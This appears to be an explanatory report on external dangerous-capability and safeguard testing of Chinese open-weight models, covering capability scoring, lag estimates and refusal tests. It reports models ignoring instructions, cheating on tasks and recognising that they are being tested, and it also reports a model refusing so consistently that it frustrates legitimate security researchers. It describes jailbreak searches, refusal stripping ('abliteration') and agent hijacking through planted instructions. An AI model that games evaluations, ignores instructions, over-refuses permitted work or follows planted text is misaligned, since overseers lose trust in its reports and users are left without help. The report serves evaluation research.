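# External Dangerous Capability Assessments of Chinese Frontier AI Models

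## Chinese frontier models and who tests them

In an external dangerous capability assessment, people other than its developer test an AI model for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or assisting weapons work. Chinese companies now release some of the strongest models that anyone can download, but they publish little about those models' dangerous capabilities, so most public knowledge of them comes from outside testers. Some testers work for governments, some sell security services, and at least one competes with the companies whose models it tests.

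### The developers and their models

Four companies matter most. DeepSeek makes the R and V models, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, develops the Kimi models and runs an assistant of the same name, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, which makes GLM, in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, a name some sources still use. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. These details about Z.ai come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which is part of the standards agency NIST.

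In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Its strength surprised observers abroad. As Webster (2026) recounts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, people have speculated ever since that Beijing will force Chinese developers to close their models, but the open releases have continued. DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, in May 2025 and V3.1 in August. CAISI tested all three models that year and noted that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

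Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July but held back the weights, which let other people run the model, until 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Xinhua report *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026).

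Z.ai also launched GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights. On 14 August 2026, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out on 25 August, three days early according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 was still the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of CAISI publications in late November 2026.

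American government tests have concentrated on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so there is probably less evidence on Alibaba's Qwen, even though it is one of the big open model families. Alibaba released the Qwen3 family in April 2025 and Qwen3-Next-80B that September. CAISI used Qwen3-Next-80B as a comparison on political content in its work on Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Why open weights change the question

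A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own servers, so it can screen requests, ban customers, patch weaknesses, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. People can then run copies on private machines that nobody monitors, and they can remove the safeguards.

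Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer trains into the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitors and access rules that a company runs around a model it hosts. According to a ChinaTechNews summary, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai used both for GLM-5.3, training the model to reject malicious tasks and adding systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the model-level safeguards, and can remove those too. CAISI mentions one method, "abliteration", which strips refusal behaviour out of the weights.

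The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to test and defenders a little time to prepare, but it gave Z.ai no lasting control over who uses the model. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of closed models, require organisations to register before using the models they consider most capable of security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Open weights also have benefits, and UK AISI lists several. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. Users can adapt the model to a narrow task, and the developer cannot change or withdraw their copy. Some safety research also requires the weights. These benefits help explain why the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy, with much of that use hard to track.

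Open weights are mostly good for testers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on its own cloud servers without needing permission or sending any queries to Z.ai's service. But to measure the full ability of the American models in the same assessment, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before K3's weights did, and the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time.

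A company can also alter a hosted model from one week to the next, whereas a finding about the published GLM-5.2 weights applies to every unmodified copy. However, testers who download a model have to run it properly themselves. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores to check that its copy worked correctly, and it warned that tests through a hosted service might produce different results, especially on security and safeguards.

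### Capability, safeguards and propensity

"Is this model dangerous?" runs together several things that testers measure separately.

Capability is what a model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. In ExploitBench, a capability test from Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model scores more points for building a more powerful attack.

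Safeguards are meant to keep people from misusing that ability. CAISI tests them by giving a model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, first on their own and then inside published jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse). It then counts how often the model complies.

In tests separate from its hacking trials, the security research firm Irregular examined GLM-5.3's propensities, meaning what the model tends to do when left to choose. Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) covers the same work.

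If a model refuses a hacking task and the tester marks it as a failure, the tester has mistaken a safeguard for a lack of capability. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some tasks, UK AISI tried them again. CAISI turns off the American models' system-level safeguards when it measures capability and turns them back on when it measures safeguards. It tests the Chinese models without system-level safeguards in both cases, since that is how they would run on a user's own machine.

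Whether a model is open or closed also affects how much weight to give its test results. Good safeguards on a closed model can keep a dangerous ability out of most people's reach. A determined user can remove them from an open model, so CAISI treats its safeguard scores as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A poor safeguard score for an open model is a reason for concern, but a good one is only mildly reassuring, so capability results matter more.

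Propensity is probably the hardest of the three to measure, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes a research lab's finding that Chinese models have become much more likely to notice that they are being tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional.

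Some tests don't fit this scheme neatly. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. The user is the victim, and the tests measure whether the model can tell the user's instructions from the attacker's. CAISI reports these results under a separate heading, agent security. Tests of political slant are closer to propensity tests, since they measure what a model tends to say about China when asked.

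### The evaluators

Government institutes have done the most systematic testing. CAISI is unusually well placed to compare Chinese and American models because it can download the Chinese ones, as anyone can, and test the American ones without their outer filters. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which aims to keep the United States in the lead in AI, and it presented its DeepSeek findings as part of that effort. UK AISI has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. Its stated concern is how long defenders have to prepare before downloadable models match the abilities of today's best closed models. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published a test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*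 (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Non-profits have no product to sell, but they have views about AI risk and donors who share them. The most notable is METR, in Berkeley, California, which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. METR can download open models and test them without the developer's help.

Commercial testers often publish within days or weeks of a release. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had each evaluated GLM-5.2 about a week after it appeared, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Irregular tested GLM-5.3. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports the results of an examination of political content by Vals AI, which sells model evaluations. An alarming result brings a security firm attention and perhaps customers, which is a reason to examine its method closely but not to dismiss the result.

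Rival developers have the most obvious conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested the hacking ability and safeguards of Z.ai's model and compared the safeguards with Claude's. Anthropic stands to gain if customers and governments come to see open release as reckless. But it also knows how to get strong performance out of a model, and anyone who doubts its claims about GLM-5.3 can download the same weights and try to repeat the work. Its claims about Claude are harder to check because Claude's weights aren't public.

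Chinese groups are closer to the developers and to the officials who regulate them. Concordia AI is an AI safety consultancy in Beijing. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, both tests frontier models for risks and builds its own models. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research body under the industry ministry. These groups can readily test in Chinese, and a Chinese company may find their criticism easier to accept than criticism from Washington. They also work in a country where the state has a strong interest in the developers' success.

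The table gives the principal government and commercial tests by date of publication.

| Evaluator | Model | Published | Domains tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | 30 Sept 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 Dec 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, political content |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics |
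| Graphistry; Semgrep (in Axios) | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Cyber |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cyber |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, hijacking, refusals on hacking and biology |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | Cyber |
| CAISI (in Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | 17 Sept 2026 | Cyber |
| Anthropic (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | 29 Sept 2026 | Cyber, safeguards |
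| Vals AI (Ozerov) | Several, including GLM-5.3 Flash | 12 Oct 2026 | Political content |
| Irregular (in AsiaOne) | GLM-5.3 | Oct 2026 | Cyber, following instructions |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute (in 日本時事新聞) | GLM-5.3 | 30 Oct 2026 | Cyber |

Most of these assessments focus on cyber capabilities. Only CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 covers biology, and it tests what the model will answer without checking whether its answers are correct. UK AISI cautions against inferring a model's other capabilities from its cyber results, so even for GLM-5.3, the most heavily tested of these models, only the cyber capabilities are well understood.

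## How outside testers measure capability and lag

An estimate that Chinese models are eight months behind American ones depends on how testers run the models, which tests they set and how they combine the scores. CAISI has published its methods in some detail. Its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro ("V4") and GLM-5.2 followed nearly the same steps.

### Running the model

CAISI downloads the weights and loads them onto cloud servers. It then uses the developer's recommended settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model reads before any task), the maximum input and output length, the randomness of its word choices and the highest level of reasoning effort. For GLM-5.2, CAISI chose the version of the weights that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users.

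CAISI checks for mistakes in the set-up by reproducing a score the developer published on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. For V4 it used GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most other people get wrong. For GLM-5.2 it added the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. A matching score is good evidence that the copy works, but probably weaker evidence about long tasks with tools, where a fault might appear only after many steps.

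CAISI then ran its main tests on V4, using nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In SWE-Bench Verified, for example, a model must fix real faults that users reported in popular open-source programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

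For tasks with many steps, a model needs an agent program that runs its commands and shows it the results. CAISI gives every model the same simple agent, the ReAct agent from UK AISI's Inspect software. CAISI also sets a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The budget is 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so without the low weight on total input, rereading would use up most of the budget.

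Models can also cheat on agent tasks, and CAISI has developed AI tools that search the transcripts for it.

### Turning many scores into one

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and published a table of separate benchmark scores. K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems (93.1% to 91.8%) but much lower on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40.0% to 73.5%). The table did not give an overall measure of the gap between the two models.

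For V4, CAISI combined the scores with Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and exam questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. It uses the simplest version, which has one formula:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's capability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole table of results. For the V4 evaluation, the table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

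The formula is easier to interpret as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). If we take the ratio of two models' odds on the same task, the task's difficulty cancels out, and the ratio depends only on the difference in their capabilities. CAISI scales capability so that a difference of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold change in the odds.

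CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 at 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any particular task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so V4's are 1 to 14, and V4 solves it about 7% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves an easier task 99% of the time, V4 solves it about 88% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the two errors are independent, the true ratio is plausibly between 11 and 18.

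That ratio applies to single tasks, not to benchmark averages. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles and V4 solved an estimated 32%, so the ratio of their odds of success is only about 5. A benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models solve easily and some that neither can solve, which narrows the gap between their averages.

A more serious limitation is that the formula gives each model a single capability score. V4 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks, but its overall score was 199 points lower because it did much worse at hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. The overall score alone doesn't show this unevenness. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that a fitted IRT model can reveal it, because it predicts which tasks an AI model of a given ability should pass.

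The overall result also depends on the weights. CAISI counts each domain equally, and each benchmark equally within its domain. Abstract reasoning, which had only one benchmark in the V4 evaluation, therefore counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. This is a reasonable way to stop mathematics from dominating, but it is a judgement about what "overall" means. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report on a related family of statistical models, argue that explicit modelling makes benchmark results more accurate and reliable. Explicit modelling also makes judgements about weighting easier to see.

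### From a score to a lag in months

The simplest way to measure lag is to find an earlier American model with about the same score and count the months between the two releases. V4, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. UK AISI measures its separate cyber lag similarly, by matching models on its own hacking tasks.

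CAISI also fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, which it defines as those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines begin at the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models started to reason at length before answering. The horizontal distance between the lines is another estimate of the lag, and it was roughly eight months in the V4 evaluation.

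CAISI's lag estimates of eight months in April and six in June do not establish that the lag fell, because V4 and GLM-5.2 come from different companies and CAISI changed the tests. The GLM-5.2 results leave out ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning benchmark on which V4 did poorly, and this may explain part of the apparent improvement.

A lag of this kind also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which can differ from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), estimates both. It puts the first at about five months for Kimi K3. For the second, it projects that on current trends Chinese models will take until March 2027 to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, eleven months after its April 2026 launch. The second figure is a forecast, so it's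 much less certain, but it's closer to what defenders need to know to prepare for the day when anyone can download a model as good as today's best.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's own results put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5. The two used different benchmarks, so their results could both be correct. V4 did worst on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek's report featured.

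| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

Private benchmarks guard against contamination. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that models may have been trained on public test questions, or very similar ones, which can inflate their scores. A developer can also tune a model towards well-known tests without copying any questions. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on two separate sets of benchmarks, one public and one private. Both sets show the same trend, but the public set understates the gap by almost a factor of two.

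CAISI also committed to its benchmark suite in advance, so it couldn't drop the benchmarks on which V4 did well. DeepSeek may have had good reasons for selecting the benchmarks it reported, but readers can't tell whether it chose them before or after seeing the scores.

These precautions don't make CAISI's suite neutral. CAISI still chose what to include, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench to see whether its tasks are fair. ARC-AGI-2 is only "semi-private", since a few third parties may have seen its tasks. CAISI also ran V4 on only a subset of the hacking puzzles and used IRT, a statistical model, to estimate its results on the rest.

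Even so, CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to V4's general ability. The same disagreement came up over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai placed between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

### What can move the results

CAISI measures capability with the American models' system-level safeguards off, but turns them on to test refusals and resistance to attack. On tasks that the safeguards block, such as some hacking work, the gap between GLM-5.2 and a closed American model may therefore be much smaller for an ordinary user than the capability charts show, and GLM-5.2 may even be the better choice.

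CAISI tested every model with its model-level safeguards on and didn't test any copies with them removed, so refusals could have lowered some capability scores for both Chinese and American models.

CAISI's results may not hold for a Chinese company's own hosted service. Tests on a third-party host will understate an open model's capability if the host runs a degraded copy. CAISI avoids this by using its own servers, but *How far behind are open models* notes that people with private benchmarks may send their questions to third-party hosts to keep the questions secret.

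Small details of the test setup can change scores considerably. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. On one test, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% and Mythos Preview 97.7%, so the prompt could affect the score more than the choice of model. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to its system prompt, agent program and token budget.

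Two official scores for the same model can also differ. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, published on 17 July 2026, gave the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% in their assessment of Kimi K3. The difference is too small to change anyone's view of GLM-5.2, but it suggests that gaps of two or three points may not mean much.

K3's overall cyber score is less reliable because it rests entirely on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which all involve flaws in the same piece of browser software. The other models' scores draw on a wider range of hacking work. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge this and give K3 a wider margin of error, but that may not fully account for the problem if K3 is unusually good or bad at this kind of exploit.

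### Other estimates of the overall gap

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also uses IRT. As scaling01 explains, the ECI estimates both how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. CAISI's simpler formula omits the second estimate. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 for which it had scores for both countries, then found the last time the leading American model was no more than one point better. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

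In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly matches a comparison of Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. From January to late May, open models were four months behind on average. That figure counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model's lead was not statistically significant. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which would make the lag about seven months. The estimated lag therefore ranges from four to seven months, depending on the method.

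Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure for the lag may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because developers of closed models don't always release their best ones.

In July, Kimi K3 set off a new argument about how far Chinese models lag. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* was more cautious and suggested three to five months. But K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, so the improvement may have been roughly what people would have expected from earlier Chinese models.

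The estimated lag depends heavily on the index. scaling01 put K3 less than two months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight. The lag was about three times as long on the broader ECI.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
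| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with strict matching |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3, or 6.1 by trend line |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6, or 2.9 by trend line |

Based on this evidence, a fair estimate of the lag in general capability in mid-2026 is four to eight months. The lower figures come from lenient matching or narrower tests, while the private benchmarks give estimates nearer the upper end.

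Some widely reported figures measure the gap in scores rather than in time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A gap in scores can be small even when one side is many months ahead, especially if both sides' models already solve most of the tasks.

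The lag may also grow again. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese developers contend with export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

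## Refusing harmful requests

Whether a capable model helps an attacker depends partly on whether it complies with harmful requests. In January 2025, researchers got DeepSeek R1 to comply with every harmful request they tried. By mid-2026, the newest Chinese models refused most or all such requests when asked directly. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests when testers used well-known jailbreaks, but it did similar work when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with almost all harmful requests when testers tried to get around its refusals.

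### How testers score refusals

A refusal test starts with a list of requests that a model should refuse. The tester gives the model each request plainly and then again with a jailbreak, and a grader, often another AI model, decides whether each answer complies. This gives one compliance rate for plain requests and another for jailbroken requests. Researchers usually call the second rate the attack success rate.

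The plain rate measures how often a model refuses when someone simply asks, and the jailbroken rate measures how often it refuses when someone tries to get around its safeguards. If a tester averaged the two, a model that refused every plain request and no jailbroken ones would score 50%, which doesn't describe what either sort of user would experience. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a test of plain requests by Tech Against Terrorism, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 leading models. Each prompt was a single question with no jailbreak and no second attempt, which the article calls close to the easiest examination a model could face.

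The jailbroken rate also depends on how hard the tester tries. Some testers apply one fixed jailbreak to every request, while others make many attempts and count a success if any of them works. If a single attempt works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The same model could therefore have an attack success rate of 10% or 88%, so comparing two models means little unless the tester attacked both equally hard. The type of attack can also change how models rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models from leading developers and found that they ranked differently in longer conversations than on single prompts.

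A model may agree to help and then give a vague or useless answer, so CAISI scores detail as well as compliance. For each request, it lists keywords that a relevant answer would contain and measures the share that appear in the response. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the most effective jailbreak tended to lower that share. The measure is only a rough guide to usefulness, because an answer can contain all the keywords and still be wrong.

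Choosing the requests is especially difficult in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. For example, Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code with its models, but an attacker may want to scan the same code too. CAISI's 30 hacking requests cover planning attacks, building exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Each has a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, which avoids the ambiguity and makes the grading fair, since no responsible developer would want its model to help. It also makes the test easier than real life, where attackers don't have to state their purpose.

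CAISI's test used only thirty requests, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that complied with three would score 10%, but its true compliance rate on similar requests could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. The test can separate a model that nearly always refuses from one that nearly always complies, but it can't reliably rank two models that both refuse most requests.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on CAISI's set of malicious requests but be useless. A low compliance rate is good only if the model still helps with legitimate work, which these requests don't measure.

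### DeepSeek R1 and the 100% result

The best-known refusal result for a Chinese model is also one of the earliest. On 31 January 2025, researchers from Cisco, the American networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours that includes cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activities. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero to make the results repeatable, and people helped verify the successes.

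The program found a working jailbreak for all 50 requests for less than $50 in total. The attack success rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1 and ranged from 36% to 96% for the other models, according to SecurityWeek.

A sample of 50 was large enough for the main finding. A program that succeeds 50 times out of 50 very likely has a true success rate above 93% across the whole collection. The same calculation gives a rate between 16% and 40% for o1, so the difference between R1 and o1 was not luck.

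The sample was too small to show that R1 was uniquely bad. A rate of 96% is 48 successes out of 50, and a difference of two requests could easily be chance. One reader commented under Cisco's post that its chart showed Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o doing little better than R1. The 50 requests also covered six categories of harm, and about eight requests per category is too few to say much about cybercrime in particular.

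Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, naming reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), step-by-step reasoning and distillation. Step-by-step reasoning could plausibly have this effect, since a model that reasons about a request at length might reason its way to breaking its rules. But o1 also reasons at length, and it had the lowest attack success rate of any model in the test. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little work into refusals, although the test can't establish that either. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells security for AI applications and its post advised companies to buy protection from third parties.

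Press coverage confused the two rates. The 50 prompts were harmful requests, and the program supplied the jailbreaks, but Dyos (2025) wrote in the *Fortune* article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that the researchers had used 50 common "jailbreak" prompts. Cisco's own statement that R1 failed to block a single harmful prompt could mislead readers in the same way, because it sounds as though R1 would comply even without a jailbreak. Cisco didn't publish a rate for plain requests, so we can't tell from its test how often R1 would have refused them.

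The security company Protect AI also found R1 weak in *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models*. It ran a library of attacks against each model and rated R1 high risk, with attack success rates above 70% in several categories. It rated Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B medium risk, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet low risk. Its figures for R1 were lower than Cisco's, possibly because Cisco's program searched for an attack that suited each request.

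Protect AI's rating is one of the few published results on Qwen, but it covers a small Qwen3 model, so it is weak evidence about Alibaba's strongest models. It does suggest that Chinese models differed considerably even in 2025.

### CAISI's comparison with American models

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better.

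TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gave ranges from the same evaluation. With public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models produced detailed answers to harmful requests in 95–100% of tests, compared with 5–12% for the American models. These figures differ slightly from the 94% and 8%, probably because they cover a different selection of models or requests, but the gap is about as large.

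The American group included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes. If the 8% is an average of all four American models, gpt-oss complied at most about a third of the time, even if the other three refused everything, which is far below R1-0528's 94%. An open-weight model can therefore resist jailbreak prompts much better than DeepSeek's models did, as long as nobody alters its weights.

### Stronger refusals in 2026

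By 2026, most leading models were good at refusing plainly worded harmful requests, so a good refusal rate on such requests no longer distinguishes one developer from another. *A Safety Report*, by researchers at Fudan University and other institutions, gave GPT-5.2 an average safety score of 91.59% on standard tests and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 88.06%. Most of the models tested did well on refusal benchmarks such as StrongREJECT, but the researchers also found weaknesses under attack.

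*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study by the AI safety group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 100% of plain requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that jailbreaks requiring little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. Jailbreaking hardly reduced the model's ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it probably gave substantive answers rather than merely agreeing to help.

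Struppek and colleagues don't say how many requests they used, so it's hard to judge how precise those figures are, but the difference between 0% and 98% is too large for that to matter much. They ran the tests through DeepSeek's own service, and any filters the company may have added there didn't stop the attacks.

V4 would rank among the safest models in the world if judged only on plain requests, but its results under jailbreaking suggest no change since R1. DeepSeek probably trained V4 to recognise harmful requests, but not to keep refusing when users tried to jailbreak it.

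CAISI tested each model with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it, and GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious hacking requests. CAISI judged it potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. However, GLM-5.2 was less cautious than the American models about sensitive biology questions.

Public jailbreaks are a fairly mild test, because developers can find them as easily as attackers can and train their models to resist them. CAISI's result shows that GLM-5.2 withstood these known attacks, but an attack designed for GLM-5.2 might have worked better.

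CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. It measured how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or its safeguards intervened. GLM-5.2 never refused. Unlike the 30 malicious requests, these tasks had no stated criminal purpose, so whether GLM-5.2 refuses seems to depend more on the stated purpose than on the work itself.

GLM-5.2's willingness to write exploits makes its resistance to jailbreaks less reassuring, because a hacker may be able to get an exploit just by asking, without explaining what it is for. Still, this willingness isn't necessarily a mistake by Z.ai. Security researchers build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them.

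SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. This is good evidence that Claude was harder to misuse, but it also suggests that Claude would have frustrated legitimate security researchers.

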